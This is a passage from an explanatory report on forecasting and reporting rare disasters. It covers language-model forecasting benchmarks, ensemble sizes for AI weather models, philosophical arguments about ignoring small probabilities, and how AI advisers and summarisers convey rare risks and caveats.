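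The 29 models differ in many ways besides capability, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Llama 3.1, a family of models that Meta released in 2024. Two have 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and two have 405 billion. At each size there is a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. Each version continued 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series ten times. The errors at 210 steps ahead, measured by the CRPS, were:

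| Version | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Epidemics, median | Straight-line growth, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 3,100 | 190 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion, instruct | 1.1 million | 230 | 7.3 |
| 405 billion, base | 67,000 | 680 | 5.8 |
| 405 billion, instruct | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 23,000 | 5.8 |

The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest 10 per cent of series. Greater size and further training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse. In the smaller model, further training multiplied the error by more than ten in 41 per cent of series but hardly changed the median error. In the larger model, it multiplied the error by more than ten in 63 per cent of series and raised the median error 34-fold.

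None of the simulated populations had more than a million people, so an error of 3.6 × 10¹⁶ daily infections is billions of times larger than any possible daily count. Anyone who knew the numbers were infections could have ruled out such a forecast. The models were given only the numbers, so this is a good test of how they extend a trend but a poor guide to how they would forecast from a full description of an epidemic.

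### Results from later tests

In November 2026, Lee, Merrill and colleagues published a larger version of *ForecastBench-Sim* that tested 24 models, including newer ones such as DeepSeek V4 Flash. They replayed each simulated world 1,000 times from the same starting point with different random numbers. This let them score a forecast against the true range of outcomes rather than a single outcome.

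Their results do not repeat the May finding. In the strategy game, more capable models forecast quantities better at every horizon, with an overall correlation of +0.59. This includes the longest horizon, 150 turns, where the May study had found a correlation of −0.36. In a simulated epidemic, the correlation was +0.75. This time the models received the disease's characteristics as well as a list of numbers, which probably helped. The two studies also used different models, questions and scoring, so it is unclear which change removed the effect. It would be premature to tell a buyer that a weaker model is safer for long-range forecasts.

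In all the studies, upper quantiles were too low on average. For forecasts made 150 turns ahead, 55.8 per cent of outcomes exceeded the models' 75 per cent quantiles, when no more than 25 per cent should have. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in historical measles data.

The models also did poorly against simple methods. In the game, none beat a forecast that added the changes seen in other games to the current value, although the models had not seen those games. In the epidemic, only 7 of the 24 beat a textbook calculation based on the same report.

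Results on real-world questions are similar. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's silver shortage. The models could search news articles published before then, and had to give a range with a 90 per cent chance of containing the answer. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, captured 79.1 per cent of the answers, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, captured 61.5 per cent. Outcomes therefore fell outside the ranges two to four times as often as they should have.

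Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. The ranges failed most often for large quantities. Most models' ranges captured over 80 per cent of answers between 1 and 10, but most captured less than 65 per cent of answers above 100,000.

A model could capture every answer by giving absurdly wide ranges, so Qin and Andriushchenko also used the *interval score*. For a 90 per cent range from l to u, this is the width of the range plus a penalty for a miss:

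(u − l) + 20 × (distance from the range to the outcome, if it lies outside)

They applied this to the logarithms of the numbers, so that questions about billions did not outweigh the rest. Using logarithms also limits the effect of a large overestimate. A forecast a million times too high adds only about 14 to the distance, whereas under an ordinary CRPS it could determine a model's whole average. The choice of scale may be one reason newer models do better on some tests but not on others.

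### Asking directly about rare events

The models' five quantiles stop at the 90th percentile, like those the New York Fed publishes, so they cannot express a 1-in-100 event. Two forecasts can have the same five quantiles even if one gives a disaster a 1 per cent chance and the other gives it no chance. A 90 per cent range is still too coarse, because it usually leaves 5 per cent on each side. To calculate a CRPS from five quantiles, researchers must also assume a shape for the distribution beyond the outermost ones, and the score partly reflects that assumption.

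A forecaster can instead ask a model for the probability of a particular disaster, if someone has thought of it. Lee and colleagues did this with Micropolis, a version of the original SimCity in which cities occasionally suffer disasters. They used a version of the log score to grade forecasts on 940 questions about events that occurred in at most 5 per cent of the replays.

Every model overestimated these risks. The events had an average probability of 1.5 per cent, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 per cent. More capable models overestimated them by less. In the strategy game, rare events had an average probability of 2 per cent, but the average forecasts ranged from 13 to 34 per cent.

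Part of this exaggeration arises because the researchers chose events that the replays had shown to be rare, and the models did not know this. A model that could not tell a 2 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one might answer 10 per cent for both, and a test containing only the 2 per cent risks would make it look alarmist. A fairer test compares the models' forecasts with a base rate, meaning how often similar events happened in other simulated worlds. In Micropolis, 16 of the 24 models beat the base rate. In the strategy game only 9 did, and they were the models that gave low probabilities to everything, including events that were fairly likely.

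These results suggest that language models do not treat rare disasters as impossible when someone asks about them. But if a model forecasts 15 per cent for many risks whose true probability is 1.5 per cent, only about a tenth of the expected disasters will happen, and an overseer who receives these forecasts may stop paying attention.

The test also tends to miss even rarer events. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of never occurring in 1,000 replays. Lee and colleagues left out the 826 questions about events that never occurred, so they would usually have excluded an event that rare.

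### How many weather simulations a rare event needs

Some AI forecasters produce complete futures instead of quantiles. An AI weather model can simulate the coming days many times with little computation, and its users can then count how often a heatwave occurs. The usual scores are misleading about how many runs are needed for that count.

Suppose the runs are reliable, meaning that the real weather behaves like one more run. The expected CRPS of n runs is then (1 + 1/n) times that of an unlimited number. The chance that at least one run contains an outcome of probability p is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. These two quantities improve at very different speeds:

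| Runs | CRPS above the minimum | Chance of including a 1-in-100 outcome | Chance of including a 1-in-1,000 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 per cent | 4 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| 30 | 3.3 per cent | 26 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 50 | 2 per cent | 39 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 90 | 1.1 per cent | 60 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 7,424 | 0.01 per cent | Nearly 100 per cent | 99.9 per cent |

Someone who judged by the CRPS alone would probably stop at 30 runs. Even a forecast with 50 runs has a 95 per cent chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 outcome.

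Fahad and Singh (2026), in *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting*, found this pattern in forecasts of rain and temperature up to four weeks ahead. They used an AI model to turn four runs of a physics-based model into 90. On a set of extreme weather events, the CRPS and the error of the average forecast improved little after 20 to 30 runs, but the pinball loss for the 95 per cent quantile kept improving up to 90.

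Containing a rare outcome is also not enough to estimate its probability. With M runs, the typical sampling error of an estimated probability p is

√( p(1 − p) / M )

Fahad and Singh calculate that estimating a 5 per cent chance from eight runs gives an error of 7.7 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself. They conclude that a 1-in-100 event needs on the order of 100 runs to appear in the forecast. By the same formula, the error with 100 runs is 1 percentage point, which is as large as the event's probability.

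*Huge Ensembles Part II* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of summer 2023 made with 7,424 runs of an AI model to forecasts made with 58 runs of the same model. Risser and colleagues later compared the larger set with ECMWF's ensemble. The additional runs improved the CRPS by less than 5 per cent, but they improved a version that counts only the cases where extreme heat occurred, and only the runs that predicted it, by about 20 per cent.

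That second score is not proper, because a forecaster who always predicted extreme heat could do well on it. Simply predicting more extremes would have worsened the huge ensemble's ordinary scores and reliability, so Mahesh and colleagues checked that these had not become worse.

Ten days before a hot spell in Shreveport, Louisiana, 10 of the 58 runs exceeded the threshold for extreme heat, a probability of 17 per cent. With so few runs, the 95 per cent interval for that probability was 8.6 to 28 per cent, and a city might open cooling centres at the upper figure but not at the lower. In the huge ensemble, 1,340 runs exceeded the threshold, which gave a probability of 18 per cent and narrowed the interval to 17.1 to 18.9 per cent.

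Rarer outcomes need far more runs. For the 1-in-1,000 extremes of average land temperature, Mahesh and colleagues needed about 7,000 runs to get an unbiased estimate by simple counting. Smaller ensembles made the extremes look too mild. Fitting a curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of tails, reduced the number needed to about 3,000. Even 7,424 runs contain only about seven such outcomes, so the sampling error is still more than a third of the probability.

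Each day's forecast took 45 minutes on 256 graphics processors and filled 21 terabytes. That is much less computing than running a physics-based model thousands of times would take, but forecasters still have to condense the output, and clustering or averaging can lose the extremes that the extra runs were meant to capture.

More runs also cannot correct a model that is wrong about the weather. The 90 runs that Fahad and Singh generated varied too little, with a spread only 70 to 80 per cent as large as the typical error. Their AI model starts from a physics-based forecast, so it can inherit that forecast's mistakes. Both their system and the physics-based model missed the 2022 floods in Pakistan.

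## Treating small probabilities as zero

Even when a forecast includes a rare disaster and gives it the right probability, a reader may plan as if that probability were zero. Everyone does this with some risks, because nobody has time to consider them all. Some mathematicians and philosophers argue that it is rational to ignore any outcome whose probability is low enough, however much is at stake. Philosophers call this *discounting* small probabilities.

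### Where to put the threshold

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes three proposed thresholds:

| Proposer | Ignore probabilities below | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A man of 56 has this chance of dying within a day, and reasonable people ignore it |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | A man of 47 is this much more likely to die within a day than a man of 37, and the difference keeps nobody awake |
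| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Nobody need worry about a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row |

Buffon chose his threshold in 1777, according to Philosophy Now's *Moral Certainty*. Monton's 2019 threshold is about 200 billion times lower, though he thinks each person may choose their own, within reason. The river town's 1 per cent chance of a 500 million dollar flood is far above all three thresholds.

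People usually set a threshold to stop tiny chances of enormous stakes from determining every choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the game that first raised the problem. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n tosses. Each possible n has probability 1/2ⁿ and adds 1 dollar to the expected winnings, so they are infinite. Yet three quarters of players win 4 dollars or less. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring the very improbable cases. The game is then worth about 13 dollars with Buffon's threshold and about 50 with Monton's.

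In a newer puzzle, *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you by magic with a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. If you think there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the promise is true, the expected gain is 100 happy days, and you should hand over the wallet. If you are more sceptical, the stranger can promise more. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines the general view, *fanaticism*, as the claim that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is some larger benefit for which that probability of getting it is better than the certain benefit. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, objects that people who follow such reasoning will very probably end up poor and near death for no good reason.

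Threats raise the same problem as promises, and Weitzman's theorem about climate damage is related to it. But few real warnings resemble the mugger's offer. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that larger possible disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities. In response to the mugging objection, it argues that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. Those probabilities are contested and rest on expert judgement, but the engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost also rested on expert judgement.

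### One catastrophe described as twenty

Suppose the town's council ignores any outcome with a probability below 0.1 per cent. One forecaster reports a 1 per cent chance that the levee breaks, and the council takes this seriously. Another divides the same risk among 20 sections of the levee. Only one section can break in any season, and each has a 0.05 per cent chance of doing so. Each is below the threshold, so the council ignores all 20. It estimates the expected loss from levee breaks at 5 million dollars using the first forecast and zero using the second, although the forecasters agree about the river, the levee and the damage.

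Grouping futures into scenarios raises the same problem. If the forecaster groups the breaks by river bank, with ten sections on each side, each group has a probability of 0.5 per cent and stays in the plan, but if the breaks are grouped by section, they all drop out. Whoever chooses the groups therefore decides what counts as negligible, perhaps without knowing the council's threshold. The size of the simulation also matters. With 100,000 simulated seasons, each has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so a council that applied Buffon's threshold to single seasons would have to ignore all of them, including the ordinary ones.

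Pruss (2022) makes this point with a lottery that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 up to some large limit. With a limit of a million, the average prize is about 500,000 dollars and the worst result is losing one dollar. But every result has a probability of about 1 in a million, so someone using Buffon's threshold would have nothing left to evaluate. Pruss also considers a rule that ignores improbable results only until their combined probability reaches the threshold, but this rule does not specify which results to ignore first. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the town could ignore the ten disasters or any ten ordinary seasons.

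Kosonen discusses a partial remedy in which two outcomes count as different only if someone would prefer one to the other. If all 20 breaks cost exactly 500 million, they count as one outcome with a probability of 1 per cent. But if they cost 481, 482 and so on up to 500 million, they are again 20 outcomes, each below the threshold.

A threshold also hides differences among the risks it excludes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who exclude an improbable state no longer care whether the outcome in that state is bad or much worse. They would see no value in a safeguard that cut the damage from 5 billion to 500 million.

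### Small risks taken many times

Buffon's threshold applies to a single day. A risk of 0.0001 per day grows over a year to

1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent after 19 years. If Buffon had applied the same threshold to each hour, it would have permitted a 58 per cent chance of death within a year. The town's flood risk of 1 per cent a year, spread evenly, is only about 1 in 36,000 per day. A council that asked every morning whether to reinforce the levee, and used Buffon's threshold, would never do it.

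The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that nobody can rationally neglect probabilities, partly by considering choices made over time. Kosonen reports that Monton and Nicholas Smith, another defender of discounting, replied that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. This works well for the levee, because the council would then consider the risk over the levee's whole life, which is about 40 per cent for 50 years. But someone has to decide which choices are similar enough to combine, which is the same problem as with the 20 levee sections, except with days instead of sections.

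As a practical test, the reply suggests adding up the risk over every occasion on which the same policy applies. Someone who refuses a mugger every day for 80 years, at odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion each time, has about a 1 in 340 billion chance of ever missing a genuine offer, while someone who ignores a daily risk of 1 in 10,000 for as long has a 95 per cent chance of suffering the harm. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post, looks for a more formal justification in an assumption behind expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, but admits that some arbitrariness remains.

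Risks also add up across people. In a case from Kosonen, someone fires a gun into the air at a celebration, which gives everyone a few seconds of excitement. Each of 16,000 people has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being the one the bullet hits. Under Buffon's threshold, each person can ignore the danger and welcome the shot, yet the bullet has an 80 per cent chance of hitting somebody.

### Attempts to repair the rule

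Kosonen examines several more careful versions of discounting. The simplest drops every outcome below the threshold and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. A free lottery ticket with a tiny chance of a million dollars is then worth exactly as much as no ticket. The obvious repair is to use the tiny probabilities to break ties, but this fails in less simple cases. Take a deliberately high threshold of 3 per cent and two gambles:

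| Gamble | Chance of 10 dollars | Chance of 100 dollars | Value after dropping the 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.50/0.99 × 10 = 5.05 |
| B | 49 per cent | 2 per cent | 0.49/0.98 × 10 = 5.00 |

The gambles can be set up so that B pays 100 dollars in one case where A pays 10, and the same as A in all other cases. B is then never worse than A and sometimes better, but the rule ranks A higher.

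Other versions ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes, and these can produce circular preferences. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and probabilities below a threshold of 2 per cent are ignored. Option A pays 1,000 dollars on 1 or 2 and otherwise nothing, option B always pays 10 dollars, and option C pays 1,000 dollars on 1 and otherwise 1 dollar. A beats B because A's 2 per cent chance of 1,000 dollars meets the threshold. B beats C because C's 1 per cent chance falls below it. But C beats A, because 1 and 2 count as separate states when those two options are compared. Each state is below the threshold, and C pays 1 dollar more on every other number.

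*Tail discounting*, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023) define in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, avoids these problems. It orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores both tails except to break ties. An outcome is in the bad tail if the chance of an outcome at least that bad is below the threshold, and the good tail is defined the same way. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, tail discounting would ignore only the costliest of the 20 levee breaks, because the chance of a break at least as bad as the second costliest is already 0.1 per cent.

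This rule is alarming for someone worried about disasters, though, since it discards outcomes because they are the worst. With a threshold of 2 per cent, the town would ignore its floods whether they cost 500 million or 5 billion. Expected shortfall does nearly the opposite, because it averages only the worst outcomes.

Tail discounting can also lead people to pay for something they could have kept for free. According to Kosonen, this happens because combining gambles can push an outcome's probability below the threshold. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a storm, and in a storm the levee has a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking. The town has booked pumps that would prevent the disaster, and it will pay 1 million dollars for them if a storm comes. The council treats probabilities below 0.1 per cent as zero.

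- Before the storm, the overall chance of disaster without pumps is 0.05 per cent, so the council ignores it. The booking has an expected cost of 100,000 dollars, and the council gladly pays a 10,000 dollar fee to cancel it.
- If the storm comes, the chance of disaster rises to 0.5 per cent. The council can no longer ignore it and books the pumps again at the original price.

Whatever the weather, the council ends up 10,000 dollars worse off than if it had left the booking alone. It could avoid this by *resolute choice*, which means making a plan in advance and sticking to it. But a resolute council that had cancelled the pumps would have to go without them even when the probability of a storm was five times the threshold below which it treats probabilities as zero.

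Kosonen concludes that such problems undermine discounting as a theory of how to pursue one's goals rationally. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for choosing which outcomes to ignore leads either to fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context does not help.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Refusing to discount small probabilities also leads to problems, as Beckstead and Thomas show with a story. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by 0.1 per cent. After about 700 trades the ticket has a 50 per cent chance of working. After 50,000 trades the chance is below 1 in 10²¹,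 and the person dies that night.

There are only three ways to respond, each with a cost:

- *Reckless* theories accept every trade, and so give up a certain good for an almost impossible one. They also imply that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, beats every finite certainty.
- *Timid* theories refuse at some point, and so reject an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny fall in its probability. One way to justify this is to put an upper limit on how valuable outcomes can be, but then the value of helping people today can depend on how many good lives there have been in distant galaxies.
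- *Non-transitive* theories hold that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first.

Tail discounting is a timid theory, but it does not rule out all long shots. With a threshold of 0.00001, a probability of 0.000011 still counts, so a large enough prize with that probability beats any certain benefit.

Timidity looks worse when applied to harms. Under tail discounting with a threshold of 0.1 per cent, a 0.1001 per cent chance of one flooded cellar counts as worse than a 0.0999 per cent chance of losing the whole town. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about harms, partly because further years of suffering do not seem to matter less as they accumulate. But recklessness about harms is also hard to accept, because it means taking a terrible certain loss to avoid a minute chance of a sufficiently larger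 one.

These paradoxes arise only when the stakes can grow without limit, or at least become enormous. The town's losses cannot grow that large, and its disaster has a probability of 1 per cent, so it can compare the cost of a stronger levee with the expected damage without becoming fanatical. Refusing Pascal's mugger does not give a person a good reason to ignore a 1-in-100 flood.

### When the calculation may be wrong

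A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion seems to offer a clearer case for ignoring it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, object that such a figure is only the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

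They suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is just over 1 in a million, or about a thousand times the reported figure. With the same two assumptions, other reported figures change as follows:

| Reported probability | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
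|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 1 million |
| Zero | 1 in 1 million |

The correction hardly affects ordinary risks but makes up most of the final estimate for tiny ones. It raises tiny probabilities because almost any alternative value is higher. The same reasoning would lower the probability of an event that a report called nearly certain.

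The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists can also make large errors when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

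One safety study put the chance that a particle collider in New York would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the roughly 30 steps in its argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety case wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting this flaw, they still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, so a flawed safety argument does not necessarily mean that the danger is real.

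The probability of catastrophe given a flaw is the weakest part of the calculation, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. If that probability is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the 1 in a billion estimate only doubles. Nobody has a good way to measure it, so the formula is more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is unreliable than for producing a better one.

Critics might also object that the argument forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply also helps against Pascal's mugger, because a stranger with magical powers might just as easily reward people who refuse to pay.

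Combining independent arguments can lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If catastrophe then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, the possibility that both arguments are flawed adds only 1 in a billion to the overall probability. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments in this way.

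Anyone who uses a threshold should therefore apply it to the corrected probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of that study's authors, speaking in Oxford, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster, which is far below even Monton's threshold. A single argument with the flaw rates above would justify a probability no lower than 1 in a million, and getting below Monton's threshold would take five independent arguments of that quality. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes low known chances, such as those in coin games, from low degrees of belief. Coin games easily produce probabilities as small as Monton's threshold, but such probabilities are very hard to justify for real disasters.

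### Ignoring a risk and leaving it out of a report

Monton proposes discounting small probabilities as a rule for making decisions, and Smith holds only that people may discount them, not that they must. Even if discounting is sometimes rational, neither claim justifies reporting a small probability as zero. If each person may choose their own threshold, an adviser who removes everything below 1 in 10,000 has made that choice for the overseer. An overseer with a threshold of 1 in a million cannot recover the missing outcomes, but if the report includes them, an overseer with a higher threshold can easily ignore them.

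The adviser may also see only part of the risk. Suppose 20 departments each leave a 0.05 per cent risk of disaster out of their reports to the mayor. Each omission looks reasonable, but if the risks are independent, the mayor faces about a 1 per cent chance of disaster that appears in none of the reports. Similarly, an adviser who assesses a single decision may not know that the overseer approves one like it every day.

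Advisers have to leave out some risks because overseers have limited time. But the overseer can set the probability below which a risk is left out, and the adviser can apply that cut-off to the combined probability of related risks over the whole period the overseer will face them.

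## How an AI adviser can report rare outcomes

After the overseer sets a cut-off and the adviser finds the risks above it, someone must write the report. Suppose an AI adviser has the river town's 1,000 simulated flood seasons, and the council must decide whether to reinforce the levee. Reinforcing it would cost 20 million dollars and prevent breaks for 50 years.

### One forecast in four forms

The shortest report an adviser can give is a central range, such as "flood damage next season will very probably be about 1 million dollars." The council could use this to set a repair budget, but would see no reason to work on the levee.

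Three representative scenarios look more informative than the range, but they leave out the levee break. If the adviser clusters the seasons by river height with k-means, it gets low, usual and high water, with probabilities of about 27, 46 and 27 per cent. The high-water scenario is only about 1.3 standard deviations above the usual height, and the levee breaks at 3, so the damage is 1 million in all three. The council could use these scenarios to plan pump crews, but it might also feel safer than it did with the range, because the levee holds even in the scenario called "high water".

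The third form is a table of exceedance probabilities and expected shortfall:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of damage above 1 million | 1 per cent per season |
| Chance of damage above 100 million | 1 per cent per season |
| Chance of at least one such season in 50 | About 40 per cent |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5 per cent | 100.8 million |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1 per cent | 500 million |

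The council can use this table to decide whether to reinforce the levee. A break adds 499 million to the ordinary damage, so reinforcement saves an average of 4.99 million per season and recovers its cost in about four seasons, ignoring interest. But the table doesn't show what would cause a break, so the council can't tell whether something cheaper would also work.

The fourth form is a short report:

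> In the main case, which covers 990 of 1,000 simulated seasons, the levee holds and floods cost about 1 million dollars. In the worst plausible case, which covers the other 10, the river rises 3 standard deviations above its usual height, the levee breaks and floods cost about 500 million dollars. The chance of this is about 1 per cent per season, but with only 10 cases to go on, a much larger simulation might put it anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. The simulation doesn't include ice jams or failure of the dam upstream. The town's engineers guess that these add 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophic flood each season, at a cost that could exceed 500 million dollars.

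Given this information, the council could reinforce the levee and also have the dam inspected. The last paragraph serves a similar purpose to the central banks' backstop, but it lists the known gaps. If the engineers' upper figure is right and such a disaster costs 500 million, it adds 2.5 million to the expected damage per season, 50% more than levee breaks add. Reinforcing the levee might do nothing to reduce that damage.

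The right response to a rare outcome depends on its cause, as it does with an economic slump. In *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, Ross (2026) criticises energy planners for showing a single band of outcomes that mixes one-off shocks, different storylines and uncertainty about how the system works. Ross runs these separately so that analysts can trace a rare outcome to its source. In the town, a break caused by an extraordinary storm is a reason to build a stronger levee, while a break that appears only if the engineers have overestimated the levee's strength is a reason to inspect it, which costs far less.

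### How readers treat rare outcomes

People weigh a rare outcome differently depending on how they learn about it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 people choices between two gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half clicked two buttons to sample outcomes as often as they liked, then made one choice that counted.

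In one problem, which resembled buying insurance, people chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Of those who read a description of the odds, 64 per cent chose the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who learned about the options by sampling outcomes. The researchers concluded that people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from samples.

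Small samples explain much of the difference between choices made from description and choices made from experience. The typical participant drew about 15 samples, or seven or eight per button, and eight draws have a 43 per cent chance of missing a loss that occurs 10 per cent of the time. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found the same difference, with small samples as its largest cause. Some of the difference remained even when the samples reflected the true probabilities.

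An adviser that lets the council browse simulated seasons needs to keep the written probability of disaster next to them, because someone who looks at 20 random seasons has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no disaster. An overseer who has worked with an AI system for months without trouble has also seen only a sample of its behaviour, and may underweight its risks for the same reason.

Sampled outcomes can still help readers understand ordinary uncertainty. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) showed participants an animation of individual draws. Participants compared two or three uncertain quantities much more accurately with the animation than with error bars. For a single quantity, the displays mostly worked equally well.

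In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018), participants decided when to leave for a bus and earned more for better choices. Those shown 50 dots, each standing for an equally likely arrival time, earned 97 per cent of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than people shown no information about uncertainty. People given written statements of uncertainty did worse than those shown the dots, and their results depended on which probability the statement quoted.

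A late bus is a common event, but the same display can leave out a rare one. Designers usually place 50 dots at the 1, 3, 5 through 99 per cent quantiles. For the town, all 50 dots fall at 1 million dollars. With 100 dots, the last one sits at the 99.5 per cent quantile and shows the 500 million dollar flood. The designer has to use enough dots to show the rarest important outcome.

### Language models that put risk into words

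Many AI advisers will describe forecasts in words, and rare outcomes can be lost in that step too. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how nine language models put forecasts into words. They built 100 artificial forecasts by combining ten probabilities, from 5 to 95 per cent, with ten degrees of certainty. For each forecast, a model received 100 numbers and a setting, such as floods, cancer or restaurant recommendations. It then picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

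Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, and took off points for phrases the model never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and the next best model scored 0.78. GPT-5.4 also always gave the same answer to the same input. The researchers then compared the phrases with published scales, including the IPCC's. GPT-5.4 differed from the scales by an average of 8 percentage points, while most of the other models differed by 24 to 41.

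No model scored above 0.40 on certainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. With a different measure of certainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.57. The models kept using phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the numbers were, and giving them the summary statistics directly did not help.

None of this evidence covers rare disasters, because the lowest probability tested was 5 per cent. The IPCC's terms for probability are also too broad to tell rare risks apart, so an adviser should give the number. Because of how readers respond to negative phrases, it should write "a 1 per cent chance" instead of "unlikely".

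A probability also doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, suggests reporting ignorance as a separate number. Each outcome gets a plausibility between 0 and 1, and these need not add up to 1. Ignorance is whatever the most plausible outcome leaves over:

H = 1 − max π(ω)

where π(ω) is the plausibility of outcome ω. In one storm forecast, the six possible risk categories have plausibilities of 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, so H is 0.4. To turn these into probabilities, Lawson sets aside 40 per cent for "unsure" and divides the other 60 per cent in proportion. The leading category then gets 0.6 × 0.6/1.35, or 27 per cent. The usual method, which divides up the full 100 per cent, would give it 44 per cent and hide the doubt.

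Lawson proposes having a language model write a public advisory from three such values: the plausibility, the ignorance and the leading outcome's margin over its rivals. This would give the model less to misread than a large table of numbers, but Lawson reports no test of the proposal.

The method also depends on the system reporting high ignorance when its forecast is unreliable. In one of Lawson's invented cases, the system rates "no severe weather" at 0.85 and the category that occurs at zero, yet reports an ignorance of only 0.15. Lawson also simulated 800 forecast days, but set the average ignorance at 0.52 for the most severe storms and 0.06 for days without a severe storm. The simulation therefore assumes that the system reports more ignorance when a rare event is coming, which is the assumption that most needs testing.

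### Caveats that disappear in AI summaries

An AI may summarise even a well-written report before it reaches the decision-maker. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) measured what happens to doctors' hedges, such as "possible pneumonia", when three language models summarise clinical documents for other clinicians or rewrite them for patients. The study used 1,200 documents with 9,184 labelled statements.

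The summaries dropped about half of the conditions. When the models kept a condition, they preserved its level of certainty less than half the time and turned it into a definite statement in about 40 per cent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 50 per cent of the conditions and preserved the level of certainty in 46 per cent of those, so about 23 per cent of all conditions appeared with their original certainty. Instructing the model to preserve uncertain statements raised this to 39 per cent.

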